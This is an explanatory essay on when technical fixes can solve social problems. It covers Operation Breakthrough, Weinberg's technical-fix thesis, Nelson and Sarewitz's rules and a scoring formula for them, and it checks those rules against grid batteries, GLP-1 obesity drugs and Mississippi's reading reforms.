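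Watkins's *HUD and PD&R's Early Contributions to Innovation in Building Technologies* describes the program's three stages. First, 22 producers designed housing systems in materials ranging from concrete and wood to plastic and metal. They then built more than 2,900 prototype homes at nine sites, from Jersey City to Seattle. The last stage, volume production, had a goal of 25,000 subsidized homes, and builders had completed 18,000 by March 1976. At the pace the 1968 law called for, the country would have finished 18,000 homes every two and a half days.

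The program built its prototypes and reached 72 percent of its target in the volume stage, but it did not change how the industry built housing. GAO's *Operation Breakthrough* (1976) found that the program had failed to show that most of its construction methods could sell. The housing market had fallen unexpectedly, and the government had suspended the subsidized mortgages that planners were counting on to create buyers. Some of the systems also had little potential to save money. The program never documented how much factory building would save, although Congress had asked.

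These causes reinforced one another. Factory housing needs steady demand more than conventional housing does, because a factory has to keep paying for its building and machinery when orders stop, while a conventional builder can hire fewer carpenters. NASA could promise its contractors a buyer because it bought their work itself, but Romney's department relied on a subsidy that the rest of the government could withdraw.

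Aerospace habits may have made the cost problem worse. Several of the firms involved, including TRW, General Electric and Boeing, did a lot of defense and space work. Weidenbaum pointed out in 1969 that such firms were used to paying heavily for the last one percent of performance. An army gets little from the second-best missile, but a somewhat worse refrigerator may sell well at half the usual price. Low-cost housing requires a lot of skill at cutting corners safely, and one executive told an interviewer that "our company doesn't know how to cut corners well enough".

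Operation Breakthrough also needed permission from many people outside the program. Watkins lists craft unions, mayors, homebuilders, zoning boards, building-code officials and neighborhoods that did not want the new homes. The program made some progress, including new labor agreements for factory-built housing and support for statewide building codes. In Watkins's view, these groups regained their influence after Romney and Finger left.

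### Small trials and the tools that lasted

Watkins, who had personal experience of the program, does not consider it a failure and blames much of its trouble on a lack of money. Congress approved only $30 million in fiscal year 1971 for the research account that supported it, less than 3 percent of Apollo's average annual cost after adjusting for inflation. The California studies were smaller still. Nobody would have expected a six-month, $100,000 contract to land a person on the moon, so it seems unfair to conclude much from the failure of such a contract to control crime.

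This defense is right that neither trial had Apollo's budget, decade of work or guaranteed customer. Officials borrowed only the techniques and some of the people. A better-funded Operation Breakthrough with a secure subsidy might well have kept some of its factories open. It is less clear whether more money would have helped the crime study. A larger team could have corrected the data and read the earlier research, but it would still have had to decide whose idea of a good outcome to use.

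Comparing results within the same movement is a better way to separate the method from the goal. Hoos found the California studies very uneven, and wrote that sanitary engineers could handle parts of the waste problem with confidence, while highway engineers had some relevant experience of transportation. Outside California, the New York City-Rand Institute worked mostly on narrow questions, such as how city departments could redeploy what they already had. By its own estimate, this work was saving the city about $20 million a year by 1972, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the city's spending on services. In *Aerospace Management Techniques*, Milliken and Morrison (1971) drew on interviews with more than 150 people and concluded that the methods transferred best to programs with clear goals and a large technical element. They expected more from many unspectacular uses than from another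 Apollo.

This pattern supports the view that the goal matters more than the method, though less firmly than it may seem to. Engineers already understood the narrow problems, so their expertise may have contributed to the successes along with the clear objectives. The favorable reports came from RAND, which was paid to do this kind of work, and from a study that NASA funded. Operation Breakthrough is also hard to classify, because it built houses, which are physical and easy to count, but its difficulties lay largely in costs, buyers and local permission.

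Many of the tools did last. HUD reports that Operation Breakthrough's testing criteria included a provision against progressive collapse, in which one failure brings down much of a building, and that no American code or standard had contained one before. Federal departments also kept their policy analysis offices, which had spread well below the top level by the mid-1970s, according to *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* (Radin, 1997). But the work changed. Early analysts had tended to accept the goals officials gave them, then found that these were usually multiple, vague and in conflict. Analysts from different offices ended up arguing with one another on behalf of their programs.

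Some practitioners settled on a more modest use of models. In *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool*, written at RAND in 1974, Strauch distinguished problems that a model can stand in for, such as the path of a projectile, from "squishy" ones that no mathematical formulation fully captures. For a squishy problem, he recommended treating the model as one view of it, much as a drawing gives one view of a solid object, and leaving the conclusion to human judgment.

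Even the narrow successes could run into the politics that the method was supposed to avoid. The deputy mayor of one large city told Milliken and Morrison that its analysts had found an arrangement of fire and police stations that would improve protection even though some stations would close. Residents objected to losing their local stations, which delayed the plan. They may have understood the analysis and still objected, because an arrangement that improves protection across a city can leave some streets farther from help.

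## What makes a technical fix possible

The engineers California hired tried to redesign systems made up of people. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought engineers might do better to leave people as they were. His paper *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways society finds unacceptable. The usual remedies are laws, education and moral appeals, which all try to change people's motives. Weinberg called this approach social engineering and considered it slow and uncertain. He wanted the government's laboratories to look for technical fixes instead, even ones that would only make a problem easier to manage.

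### Weinberg's examples and his critics

Weinberg's lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) gave two reasons why technical problems are easier than social ones. Only a few people have to agree before work can start, as when President Kennedy decided almost alone to go to the moon. It is also fairly easy to tell whether the work has succeeded. For example, a hydrogen bomb either explodes or doesn't.

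Some of Weinberg's examples of technical fixes were sensible, such as one he borrowed from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who held that safer cars would reduce traffic deaths sooner than teaching people to drive carefully. In grander examples, he credited mass production with easing poverty without the revolution Marx had expected, and the hydrogen bomb with keeping a fragile peace through leaders' instinct for self-preservation. He also mentioned, as a "really fanciful" idea, giving free air conditioners to every black family in Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots broke out in 1965, on the theory that hot weather causes riots. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reports that Weinberg later lobbied for air-conditioning the slums.

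Weinberg worked out one example in detail: using nuclear reactors to take the salt out of seawater. At the time, cities such as Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents for a thousand gallons of water. The laws of physics set a minimum of about 3 kilowatt-hours of work to remove the salt from that much seawater, and at the price he expected from giant reactors, this energy would cost about half a cent. That left roughly 19 cents for equipment, transport and wasted energy. He had "little doubt" that huge plants would appear on dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. Nobody built the one planned for Los Angeles. He was right that a technical fix was possible, since desalination now supplies many dry coastal cities, but it mostly works by forcing seawater through membranes with ordinary electricity. Nuclear power never became nearly as cheap as he expected.

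He thought the intrauterine device (IUD) was probably the most important new fix, because a woman had to decide on it only once, whereas she had to remember a pill every day. India planned to supply five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. Insertions peaked at under a million a year in the 1960s, then fell as women reported heavy bleeding and found little follow-up care. Women needed less motivation to use the IUD than other birth control, but they still needed clinics they trusted.

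Critics said that fixes like these treat symptoms. Johnston describes several versions of this complaint. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that technical fixes tend to protect the existing way of life, because their designers take it for granted when they define the problem. Another philosopher, Alan Drengson, thought that fixes were often short-lived and could hide a problem's deeper causes. Some supporters agreed that fixes treat symptoms. According to Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1968 for using technology to do this for pressing social problems.

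Weinberg had already conceded most of this. He agreed that fixes "do not get to the heart of the problem" and often replace one social problem with another. He wrote that technology would never replace social engineering, but he claimed that it gives reformers more options and more time.

The charge is often true, but it doesn't separate good fixes from bad ones. A measles vaccine does nothing about crowded housing, which helps measles spread, yet it protects the child. Weinberg's examples also included cigarette filters, which he thought were obviously better than campaigns to make people quit. They did little for smokers' health, partly because many smokers inhaled more deeply to get the same amount of nicotine. Vaccines and filters both leave people's habits alone, but the vaccine works because it blocks the process that causes the harm, whatever the child's circumstances.

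Weinberg had no general account of which problems would have a fix like the vaccine. He also had a reason to be hopeful, because he ran a large laboratory and was asking the government to put such laboratories to work on social problems.

### How experiments build a science

Richard Nelson's 2002 essay on know-how offers such an account. Nelson and the economist Edward Wolff had found that industries advance faster when they can draw on stronger sciences. This only raises the question of why some sciences are stronger than others. Nelson proposed that a science becomes strong partly because the practice it studies is easy to experiment on. The process runs roughly as follows:

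1. People isolate a practice from its normal surroundings, so that they can work on it in a laboratory or a test plant.
2. They vary it deliberately and find out soon, and without much doubt, whether each change helped.
3. Other people repeat the successful changes and build on them.
4. The results accumulate into an applied science, such as electrical engineering, that explains why some changes work.
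5. The science shows inventors which changes are worth trying next, and often gives them cheaper ways to test them.

In aircraft design, for example, an engineer can put a model wing in a wind tunnel, change its shape and measure the difference without building an aircraft. This is useful only because a wing that does well in the tunnel usually does well in the air. Nelson considered it a strict requirement that a design developed in a laboratory either withstand the varying conditions outside it or be protected from them. Even then, the final test comes in use, and engineers continue to learn from it.

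Some technologies don't follow this order. Radio came out of physics research that wasn't done to build radios. Astronomers have a strong science although they cannot experiment on stars. Nelson replied that a new technology creates new puzzles for scientists, and that astronomers borrow from experimental physics and make very precise observations. He also cited a survey in which managers of industrial research, asked which academic fields had helped them most, tended to name practical fields such as materials science and computer science rather than physics or mathematics.

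If Nelson is right, spending heavily to improve a practice that nobody understands is usually a poor bet, because researchers have little to guide them and learn slowly from their mistakes. The standard advice is to fund the science first. Nelson agreed, though he noted that scientists often give this advice for selfish reasons and warned that the science might take a very long time. The science is useful only if it connects with something people can do. In some fields, people may have to change the practice before anyone can study it properly.

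The argument also implies that small differences between fields can grow, because good experiments build a science that helps people run better ones. Researchers who cannot run good experiments may still be arguing about the basics a century later.

### Why medicine outran schooling

Nelson mainly compares medicine with schooling. Both are meant to help individuals, and in both the patient or pupil is part of the process, so the comparison is fairer than one between schools and rockets.

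In 1747 James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, gave different remedies to sailors with scurvy, which killed many of them on long voyages. The two men who received oranges and lemons recovered quickly. The navy could act on this result without knowing about vitamins, which were not discovered for more than a century. Lemon or lime juice is a definite substance, and Nelson pointed out that people told to swallow it are unlikely to get it badly wrong. In *How Medical Know-how Progresses* (Nelson 2007), he called Lind's trial a canonical case and argued that most research on the causes of disease that has improved treatment has been similarly narrow and empirical.

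The later history of scurvy is more complicated than Nelson's version. The Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice regularly until 1795. In the 1860s it switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and without a theory of why lemons worked, nobody could tell that the change mattered. A well-defined treatment can work without being understood, but people may then make it less effective without noticing.

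Nelson compared the scurvy discovery with a finding from *How People Learn*, a 1999 report by the US National Research Council. The report found that students arrive with ideas about how the world works, and that unless teachers engage with these ideas, students may learn new material for a test and then return to their earlier beliefs. This is useful, but a teacher still has to work out how to apply it to a class of 30 children who have different wrong ideas.

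Nelson gave three reasons why a teaching method that works in a laboratory school, where education researchers try out new ideas, often fails in other schools.

- Nobody can describe the method completely. The manual may list the exercises but leave out how the teacher noticed that a child was lost, or what she did about it. A school that follows the manual can't be sure it has copied the part that mattered.
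- The method may depend on conditions that the researchers did not know about. Children learn differently depending on how their classmates behave and what is happening at home, and a school controls little of this.
- The results are slow and hard to interpret. The lasting effects of a teaching method may take years to appear, and it may improve one thing that people care about while harming another.

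More research does not easily overcome these obstacles. Statistical studies of many schools find that children do better if their parents have more education and income, which schools cannot change. They also find that trained and experienced teachers get better results, which can guide hiring but reveals very little about how to teach. Brain scientists produce much more precise findings, but Nelson argued that this is because they study simple tasks under tightly controlled conditions, very unlike those in a classroom.

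Medicine also depends on skill and teamwork. Nelson described a heart operation that required manual skills the surgeon could not put into words and close coordination among several people. He called ways of dividing and coordinating work "social technologies", to distinguish them from physical technologies such as drugs and machines. But much of the know-how in an operating room is built into the equipment. An anesthesiologist can use a machine without being able to design it, and the same machine works in another hospital. Nelson could find no device in education that carries as much of the know-how, so nearly all of it has to come from the teacher. In his lecture slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, he calls education a technology with a "weak core".

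Computer-based lessons could make teaching easier to test and improve, as machines did for factory work when they took over much of the coordination from foremen. Nelson was unsure how far such lessons could go. He compared the problem to making shoes, where one size will not fit everyone but a reasonable number of sizes will fit most people. Schools might find that a few standard methods are enough, or that children vary too much.

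Governments could also make classrooms easier to study by drugging disruptive children or jailing parents whose children skip school. Nelson mentioned these measures because most people would refuse them. He wrote that a "Brave New World is not all that attractive", which recalls Weinberg's "ultimate" technical fix, the happiness drug from the same novel. So schooling lacks a technical fix partly by choice. People value individual differences among children, which also make a standard treatment hard to find.

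Some education researchers took the argument as an insult. Nelson answered that it was about their subject, not their ability. He said much the same about his own field, where he thought economists could make their science precise only by studying situations far simpler than the ones they cared about.

### Differences within medicine

Medicine and schooling differ in many ways besides how easily people can experiment. For example, drug companies can earn large profits, while nobody owns a good way of teaching fractions. Comparing diseases with one another removes some of these differences.

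Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, compared 33 diseases by asking whether researchers could safely learn from trials in people, and whether they had an animal that responded to the disease similarly enough to stand in for people. These two factors seemed to explain much of why some of the diseases had vaccines and others did not. His study of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, shows that money is not enough. HIV vaccine research had a large potential market, a high public profile and almost $1 billion a year, yet most scientists still saw no effective vaccine on the horizon when he revised the paper in 2017. A weakened live virus works well against measles but would be too dangerous to try with HIV, which makes good animal tests more important.

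Yaqub's work is better evidence for Nelson's theory than the comparison with schools, because it compares diseases within one industry, where methods and rules are similar. It isn't fully independent, since Yaqub thanks Nelson as one of the two people he owed most. Knowing that a disease has no vaccine also makes it easier to judge that the disease was hard to experiment on.

Other cases suggest that understanding and treatment can advance separately. Surgeons now treat cataracts by replacing the clouded lens with a plastic one, and Nelson found that hardly any of the inventions behind this required a better understanding of the eye. In 2007 he used cystic fibrosis as an example of the reverse, a disease that scientists understood fairly well and still could not cure. Researchers had identified the faulty gene in 1989, but the first drug to act on the defect itself did not reach patients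 until 2012. It took about 30 years to get from the gene to a treatment for most patients, even with a well-defined target and a rich industry working on it.

Breast cancer was a harder case for Nelson. Its main treatments are surgery, radiation and drugs, which are mostly physical rather than social technologies, yet doctors had disputed for decades which of them worked. He concluded that a field may progress slowly for lack of clear evidence even if little about it is social. American death rates from breast cancer have fallen by more than 40 percent since 1989, mainly through earlier detection and better drugs. They were already falling when Nelson wrote, so a field can look stuck while it is improving. He also listed obesity treatment among the difficult cases, before the current generation of weight-loss drugs.

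Nelson's 2007 paper also gives laboratories less credit than his earlier essay might suggest. Surgeons often improve a procedure by performing it, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting. Formal trials can cover only a small share of what doctors do, and doctors may change a practice before a long trial of it ends. This makes medicine a little more like teaching, but a surgeon, unlike a teacher, usually finds out fairly soon whether the work succeeded.

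### Three rules for choosing problems

In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, turned this theory into advice for governments in the journal *Nature*. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists their rules, which amount to the following:

1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that lead from the problem to its solution.
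2. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that people already have.

A technical core is the part of a technology that works much the same everywhere and that people can improve by experiment. The rules about cause and effect and about the core define when a technical fix is available. The rule about results requires a clear criterion of success. None of the three requires people to agree on goals.

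ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes how Sarewitz and Nelson illustrated the rules by contrasting vaccines with reading instruction. A vaccine deals with almost all the important variables that decide whether a child catches a disease, so it works reliably even in what they called America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. A reading method depends on the people using it. The knowledge has to reach children through teacher training, incentives and school organization, and it can fail at any of these points.

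Clear results also help people work together. Doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate around a vaccine because they can all see what it does. Vaccines have had opponents from the beginning, but Sarewitz and Nelson argued that opposition had not stopped vaccines from improving over the long term, partly because their effectiveness is so hard to deny. This claim is about the technology, and it may hold even where people refuse to use it, as in communities where measles still breaks out because too few parents vaccinate their children.

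The first vaccine, against smallpox, is more than two centuries old and came from folk wisdom and trial and error rather than basic research. Vaccine researchers since then have had a working example to improve. Sarewitz and Nelson found no equivalent in the teaching of reading, where no method or theory had stayed dominant for long. They saw no compelling evidence that schools taught reading better than they had a century earlier.

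They thought governments could still fund research on problems that fail the rules, but should describe it honestly as a search for basic knowledge and new approaches that might succeed only in the long term and had a significant chance of failing. An official who promises to cure illiteracy in five years is likely to lose the research funding when that doesn't happen.

Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change and, according to Hill, concluded that research should focus on air capture, which removes carbon dioxide directly from the atmosphere, rather than on low-carbon energy. Air capture is attractive because it acts directly on the cause of warming, people can measure how much it collects, and no driver or power company has to change anything. Since then, solar power has become cheap and spread around the world, while air capture is still expensive and removes only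 a tiny fraction of each year's emissions.

This counts against how Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules more than against the rules themselves. A solar panel has a highly standardized core and works in almost any country, and anyone can compare its cost with last year's. They may have looked at low-carbon energy as one large social problem and missed that one part of it met their rules very well. But if they could misjudge such an important case, other people will probably find the rules hard to apply too.

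### Scoring the rules

In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (2016), Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz tried to make the rules more systematic. They imagined an official who has to decide which technologies to fund and asks experts how well each one meets each rule. The experts' answers become a score *p* between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success).

The formula first turns each score into a level of confidence:

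g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

For a score of 0.5, this gives 0.5. Lower scores shrink, so that 0.2 becomes 0.104, and higher scores grow, so that 0.8 becomes 0.896. The curve is meant to describe a cautious official, who is slow to trust a technology on weak evidence and becomes confident once it has passed the halfway point. The formula then multiplies the three results and takes the cube root:

F = [g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)]^(1/3)

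Because the index multiplies the scores, a technology that scores 1 on two rules and 0 on the third has an index of zero, even though its average score is 0.67. Almudi and colleagues intended this, since they regarded all three rules as essential. Even a technology that scores 0.2 on one rule and 1 on the other two has an index of only 0.47, just below their funding threshold of 0.5. An official would fund every technology above the threshold and run the efforts in parallel, as in a crash program.

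Their first example is the 19th-century dye industry, in which chemists learned to make dyes that people had previously extracted from plants, insects and minerals. They also scored several ways of storing energy. They rated each technology low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) on each rule.

| Technology | Cause and effect | Technical core | Clear results | Cautious index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
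| Natural dyes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 0.175 |
| Synthetic dyes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 0.896 |

For natural dyes, the index is the cube root of 0.104 × 0.104 × 0.5. For synthetic dyes, all three factors are 0.896, so the index is also 0.896. Almudi and colleagues offer a second formula for an official who is desperate for something new and becomes hopeful at the first good sign. This formula raises natural dyes to about 0.37 and lowers synthetic dyes to about 0.87, so synthetic dyes still rank higher.

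The reasons for the low scores are plausible. Dyers had learned their craft by trial and error, sometimes over centuries, and the color they got depended on the local plants and the worker's skill. Nobody knew the chemical composition of the dyes. Once chemists did, they could make the same color anywhere and test changes in a laboratory. But the figures are less precise than they look. The paper's discussion rates natural dyes low on clear results, while its table uses the medium score. A low score would reduce the index from about 0.175 to 0.104.

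It is also somewhat unclear what the cause-and-effect rule measures. Almudi and colleagues marked natural dyes down largely because nobody understood how they worked. By that standard, the first smallpox vaccine would also have scored badly, although Sarewitz and Nelson used vaccines as their model of a technology that meets the rule. A technology can contain the relevant cause and effect before anyone understands it, as lemon juice did for scurvy.

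Almudi and colleagues found that following the rules does not guarantee progress, because invention is always uncertain and a promising technology can still fail. They also found that progress can happen without the rules. Their example is Alessandro Volta, who invented the electric battery in 1800 with no body of theory to guide him and no standard core to improve, and whose first results were partly accidental.

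This finding fits poorly with the formula. An honest advance scoring of Volta's work might well have given it a zero on at least one rule, and therefore a zero overall. The formula can still be reasonable advice on what to fund, since officials cannot fund every curious experiment in the hope of another battery. It is much less useful as evidence that a problem has no technical fix, because nobody can score a technology that hasn't been thought of yet.

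The dye example is also a weak test, because Almudi and colleagues chose the scores more than a century after synthetic dyes had succeeded. William Perkin discovered mauve, the first commercially successful one, by accident in 1856 while trying to make the malaria drug quinine. Chemists did not work out the ring structure of benzene, the basis of most of these dyes, until the following decade. An observer in 1860 might reasonably have given synthetic dyes 0.2 for cause and effect, 0.5 for the technical core and 0.8 for clear results. The index would then have been about 0.36, and a cautious official would have turned them down.

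## Testing the rules on batteries, obesity and reading

A rule for choosing problems is useful only if people can apply it before they know the outcome. The dye example could not test this, but Almudi and colleagues also scored the problem of storing enough electricity for a national grid, which was still open when they wrote in 2016. Richard Nelson made a similar but informal judgment about obesity in 2002, and he and Sarewitz made one about reading in 2008. Enough has happened since to check all three. These cases can show how the rules go wrong but not how often, because people tend to remember a pessimistic judgment only when it turns out to be mistaken.

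### Batteries

Solar panels and wind turbines produce power when the weather allows, so a grid that relies on them has to store some of it. Almudi and colleagues scored five storage methods using the same two formulas they had applied to dyes, one for a cautious official and one for a hopeful one.

| Option | How it stores energy | Cause and effect | Technical core | Clear results | Cautious index | Hopeful index |
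|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Chemical reactions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Pumped hydropower | Water in a high reservoir | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flywheels | A fast-spinning cylinder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Compressed air | Air in caverns or tanks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Superconducting magnets | The magnetic field of a supercooled coil | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

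With a funding threshold of 0.5, the cautious official would pay for batteries alone, and the hopeful one would add pumped hydropower.

Batteries work the same way everywhere and rest on well-understood chemistry, which would normally earn high scores. But Almudi and colleagues marked them down on every rule because they did not believe batteries could be scaled up enough. They called the size and requirements of a grid-scale system "enormous" and "physically unfeasible". They concluded that none of the five options was likely to solve the storage problem in a reasonable time, and that the world might need something significantly new or a combination nobody yet knew how to make.

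Power companies and their customers then installed batteries quickly. They added 108 gigawatts in 2025, according to IEA's *Battery storage is scaling up and taking on a larger system role*. (Gigawatts measure how fast a battery can deliver power, and one is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) California had less than 1 gigawatt of batteries in 2019 and more than 17 by 2026. At one point on the evening of March 29, 2026, they supplied over 40 percent of the electricity the state was using. Malý (2026), in *Turning point*, puts the world total for 2025 at about 257 gigawatts, which exceeded pumped hydropower's 202 for the first time. The research firm BloombergNEF's count, which covers all storage except pumped hydropower, is higher, at 307 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The firm expects another 188 in 2026, according to Colthorpe (2026), in *Global energy storage deployments will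 see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*.

Falling prices made this possible. The average lithium-ion battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, 93 percent less than in 2010, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. Packs for stationary storage cost $70. In 2026, the average rose to $117 and the price for stationary storage rose to $89, mainly because of strong demand for storage and disruptions to trade, Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. BloombergNEF still expects batteries to get cheaper, but more slowly than before.

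The ranking in the 2016 paper therefore held up well. By 2025 the world had eleven times as much battery capacity as in 2021, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and none of the other four options has grown nearly as fast. But this is only one ranking, and it depended on small choices. If Almudi and colleagues had given batteries a low score on just one rule, the cautious index would have dropped to about 0.30. Pumped hydropower would then have come first, and the cautious official would have funded nothing.

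The verdict that batteries were unfeasible was a poor prediction. A company can install rows of identical containers instead of one enormous battery, and add more when it needs them. The IEA gives a median construction time of about 275 days for a large battery project, compared with more than six years for a nuclear plant. Carmakers also paid for much of the improvement because they wanted better batteries for electric cars, and grid companies could then buy the improved batteries. The three rules cover the technology but not who else might pay to improve it.

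Better information was available in 2016. The two works on energy storage that Almudi and colleagues cite date from 2008 and 2010, and battery prices had since fallen by roughly three-quarters. A year after the paper, when the United States had less than 1 gigawatt of battery storage, the country's storage industry set a target of adding 35 gigawatts by 2025. It easily passed this target, according to S&P Global.

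The doubt about size was still partly reasonable. The storage BloombergNEF counted for 2025 could hold 747 gigawatt-hours, enough to meet the world's electricity demand for about 12 minutes. Its forecast for 2036 would raise this to about three hours at today's rate of use. Pumped hydropower can typically run for 8 to 20 hours, according to Energy-Storage.News, so it still holds at least twice as much energy as batteries do. Batteries are very good at moving solar power from noon to the evening, but they cannot yet carry a country through a week of dark, windless weather. Almudi and colleagues had asked whether each option could solve the whole problem alone, and by that standard batteries still fall short. However, an official who took the advice literally would have looked for a new invention just as batteries were becoming cheap enough to use.

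### Obesity

Nelson's judgment about obesity takes up part of one sentence in his 2002 essay. The essay lists kinds of illness for which medical research "does not demonstrate much power". Nelson gave obesity as his example of an illness where doctors cannot separate the effects of treatment from those of everything else in a patient's life. He thought such cases were not very different from education and business management.

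This view was reasonable at the time. Most people who lost weight on a diet regained it. Fen-phen, a popular combination of diet drugs, had left the American market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. Surgery to shrink the stomach worked well, but few patients had it. Obesity and related diseases kept increasing through decades of diets and public health campaigns, as OPB's *Weight loss drugs are bringing down the country's obesity rate* (2025) recounts.

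The drugs that changed this imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. GLP-1 slows digestion and acts on the brain to reduce hunger. The body destroys the natural hormone within minutes, so chemists altered its structure to make versions that last about a week. The maker of one version, semaglutide, first sold it for diabetes and has sold it in the United States for weight loss since 2021, as Wegovy. Tirzepatide, sold as Zepbound, imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone.

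Wilding and colleagues reported the main semaglutide trial in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021). They randomly assigned 1,961 adults without diabetes to a weekly injection of the drug or a placebo. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9 percent of their body weight, against 2.4 percent in the placebo group. Jastreboff and colleagues tested tirzepatide on 2,539 adults in *Tirzepatide Once Weekly for the Treatment of Obesity* (2022). People on the highest dose lost an average of 20.9 percent in 72 weeks, against 3.1 percent on placebo.

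Everyone in both trials also received advice on diet and exercise. Researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the two groups should have had similar habits and home lives on average, and the difference in their results shows the drug's effect. Nelson was therefore wrong about the obstacle as well as the outcome. Researchers had been running trials like these on weaker obesity drugs since before 2002, so they already knew how to isolate the effect of a treatment, but they had no treatment with a large effect.

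A specialist might have predicted this one. In 1998 Flint and colleagues gave GLP-1 to 20 healthy young men through a drip, and the men ate about 12 percent less at their next meal. But the study was small and nobody could yet turn the hormone into a practical drug, so an economist surveying all of medicine could easily have missed it.

The drugs may already be lowering the national obesity rate. In Gallup's surveys, the American adult obesity rate fell from a peak of 39.9 percent in 2022 to 37.0 percent in 2025, or about 7.6 million fewer adults with obesity (Halsey, 2025, *US Obesity Rates Decline in Tandem With Rise in Use of GLP-1*). By 2026 it was between 36 and 37 percent, and 15 percent of adults had tried one of the drugs for weight loss (Witters, 2026, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*). Experts told FactCheck.org there was little evidence that better diets or habits explained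 the decline, and some thought the drugs might be responsible (*Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop*, 2026).

The numbers are at least compatible with this. In 2025, 12.4 percent of adults said they were taking such a drug, according to BenefitsPRO (2025), and obesity had fallen most among people aged 40 to 64, who used the drugs most. The drugs would account for the whole drop of 2.9 percentage points if they had brought a little under a quarter of their users below the threshold for obesity. However, Gallup relies on self-reported height and weight, as CBS News notes. Government surveys that measure people directly found an obesity rate of about 40 percent in 2021–23, not clearly different from earlier years, but most of the growth in the drugs' use came later.

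The drugs have serious limits as a fix:

- **Cost.** Wegovy's list price at launch was about $1,350 a month. Patients can now pay much less, but in October 2025 only 13 states fully covered such drugs for obesity under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes.
- **Stopping.** Researchers followed 327 people from the semaglutide trial for a year after treatment ended, and found that they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found in American health records that almost 65 percent of patients without diabetes stopped taking their GLP-1 drug within a year.
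- **Causes.** The drugs do nothing about cheap, heavily processed food or towns where people have to drive everywhere. Children will keep growing up in the same conditions, and many of them may eventually need the drugs too.

A vaccine protects most people after a few doses, while a GLP-1 drug has to be taken continually, but the drug still meets the three rules well. The molecule acts directly on appetite, it is the same in every pharmacy, and anyone with a bathroom scale can see whether it is working. Dietary advice would score badly on at least the first two rules. People with obesity and the society around them were much the same in 2002 as in 2021, so the score changed because of the treatment.

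### Reading

Mississippi has become the best-known challenge to Sarewitz and Nelson's view that no way of teaching reading had brought clear and lasting gains. In 2013 the state, the poorest in the country, passed a law that changed several things at once. Schools began testing young children for reading problems. The state trained teachers in phonics, which teaches children how letters stand for sounds, and sent coaches to the schools with the weakest results. From 2015, third-graders who failed a reading test had to repeat the year unless they were exempt.

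The best measure of the results is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils in every state. Teachers have little reason to coach children for it, because it produces no scores for individual pupils or most schools. These are the average fourth-grade reading scores for public schools:

| Year | Mississippi | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 209 | 221 |
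| 2015 | 214 | 221 |
| 2017 | 215 | 221 |
| 2019 | 219 | 219 |
| 2022 | 217 | 216 |
| 2024 | 219 | 214 |

Mississippi rose from 49th among the states to 9th, at a cost of roughly $15 million a year. Part of the rise came from other states' declines after 2019, but Mississippi's own score also went up 10 points.

Critics say holding children back inflates this gain. A weak reader who repeats third grade misses that year's fourth-grade test, and is a year older and has had an extra year of teaching by the next one. The statistician Howard Wainer and two colleagues have argued that this could largely explain Mississippi's results.

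Repeating third grade probably explains some of the gains. The pupils eventually reach fourth grade, so the policy keeps them out of the average for only one year, and each later class includes repeaters from the class before. After that, the policy raises the average only through the benefit of the extra year. If a tenth of all pupils repeated third grade and each scored 20 points higher as a result, which would be a large improvement, the state average would rise by 2 points, not 10. Spencer compared Mississippi with other states in *Comprehensive Early Literacy Policy and the "Mississippi Miracle"* (2024) and attributed only a minority of the gain to repeating.

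The timing also casts doubt on how much of the improvement came from the new teaching. The state had made half of its gain, 5 points, by the federal test in early 2015. The fourth-graders who took that test had finished third grade before the promotion rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain those 5 points, but they had also had very little of the new teaching. Those points may have come from something else, such as earlier changes in schools or ordinary variation between tests.

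The evidence supports a real improvement in early reading and a weaker effect on what teenagers can understand. Mississippi's eighth-grade reading score was 253 in both 2013 and 2024, while the national score fell by 9 points, so the state improved relative to the rest of the country. Mumma and Winters (2023) found that children who narrowly failed the third-grade test and repeated the year were reading better in sixth grade than children who had narrowly passed, though they were also a year older by then.

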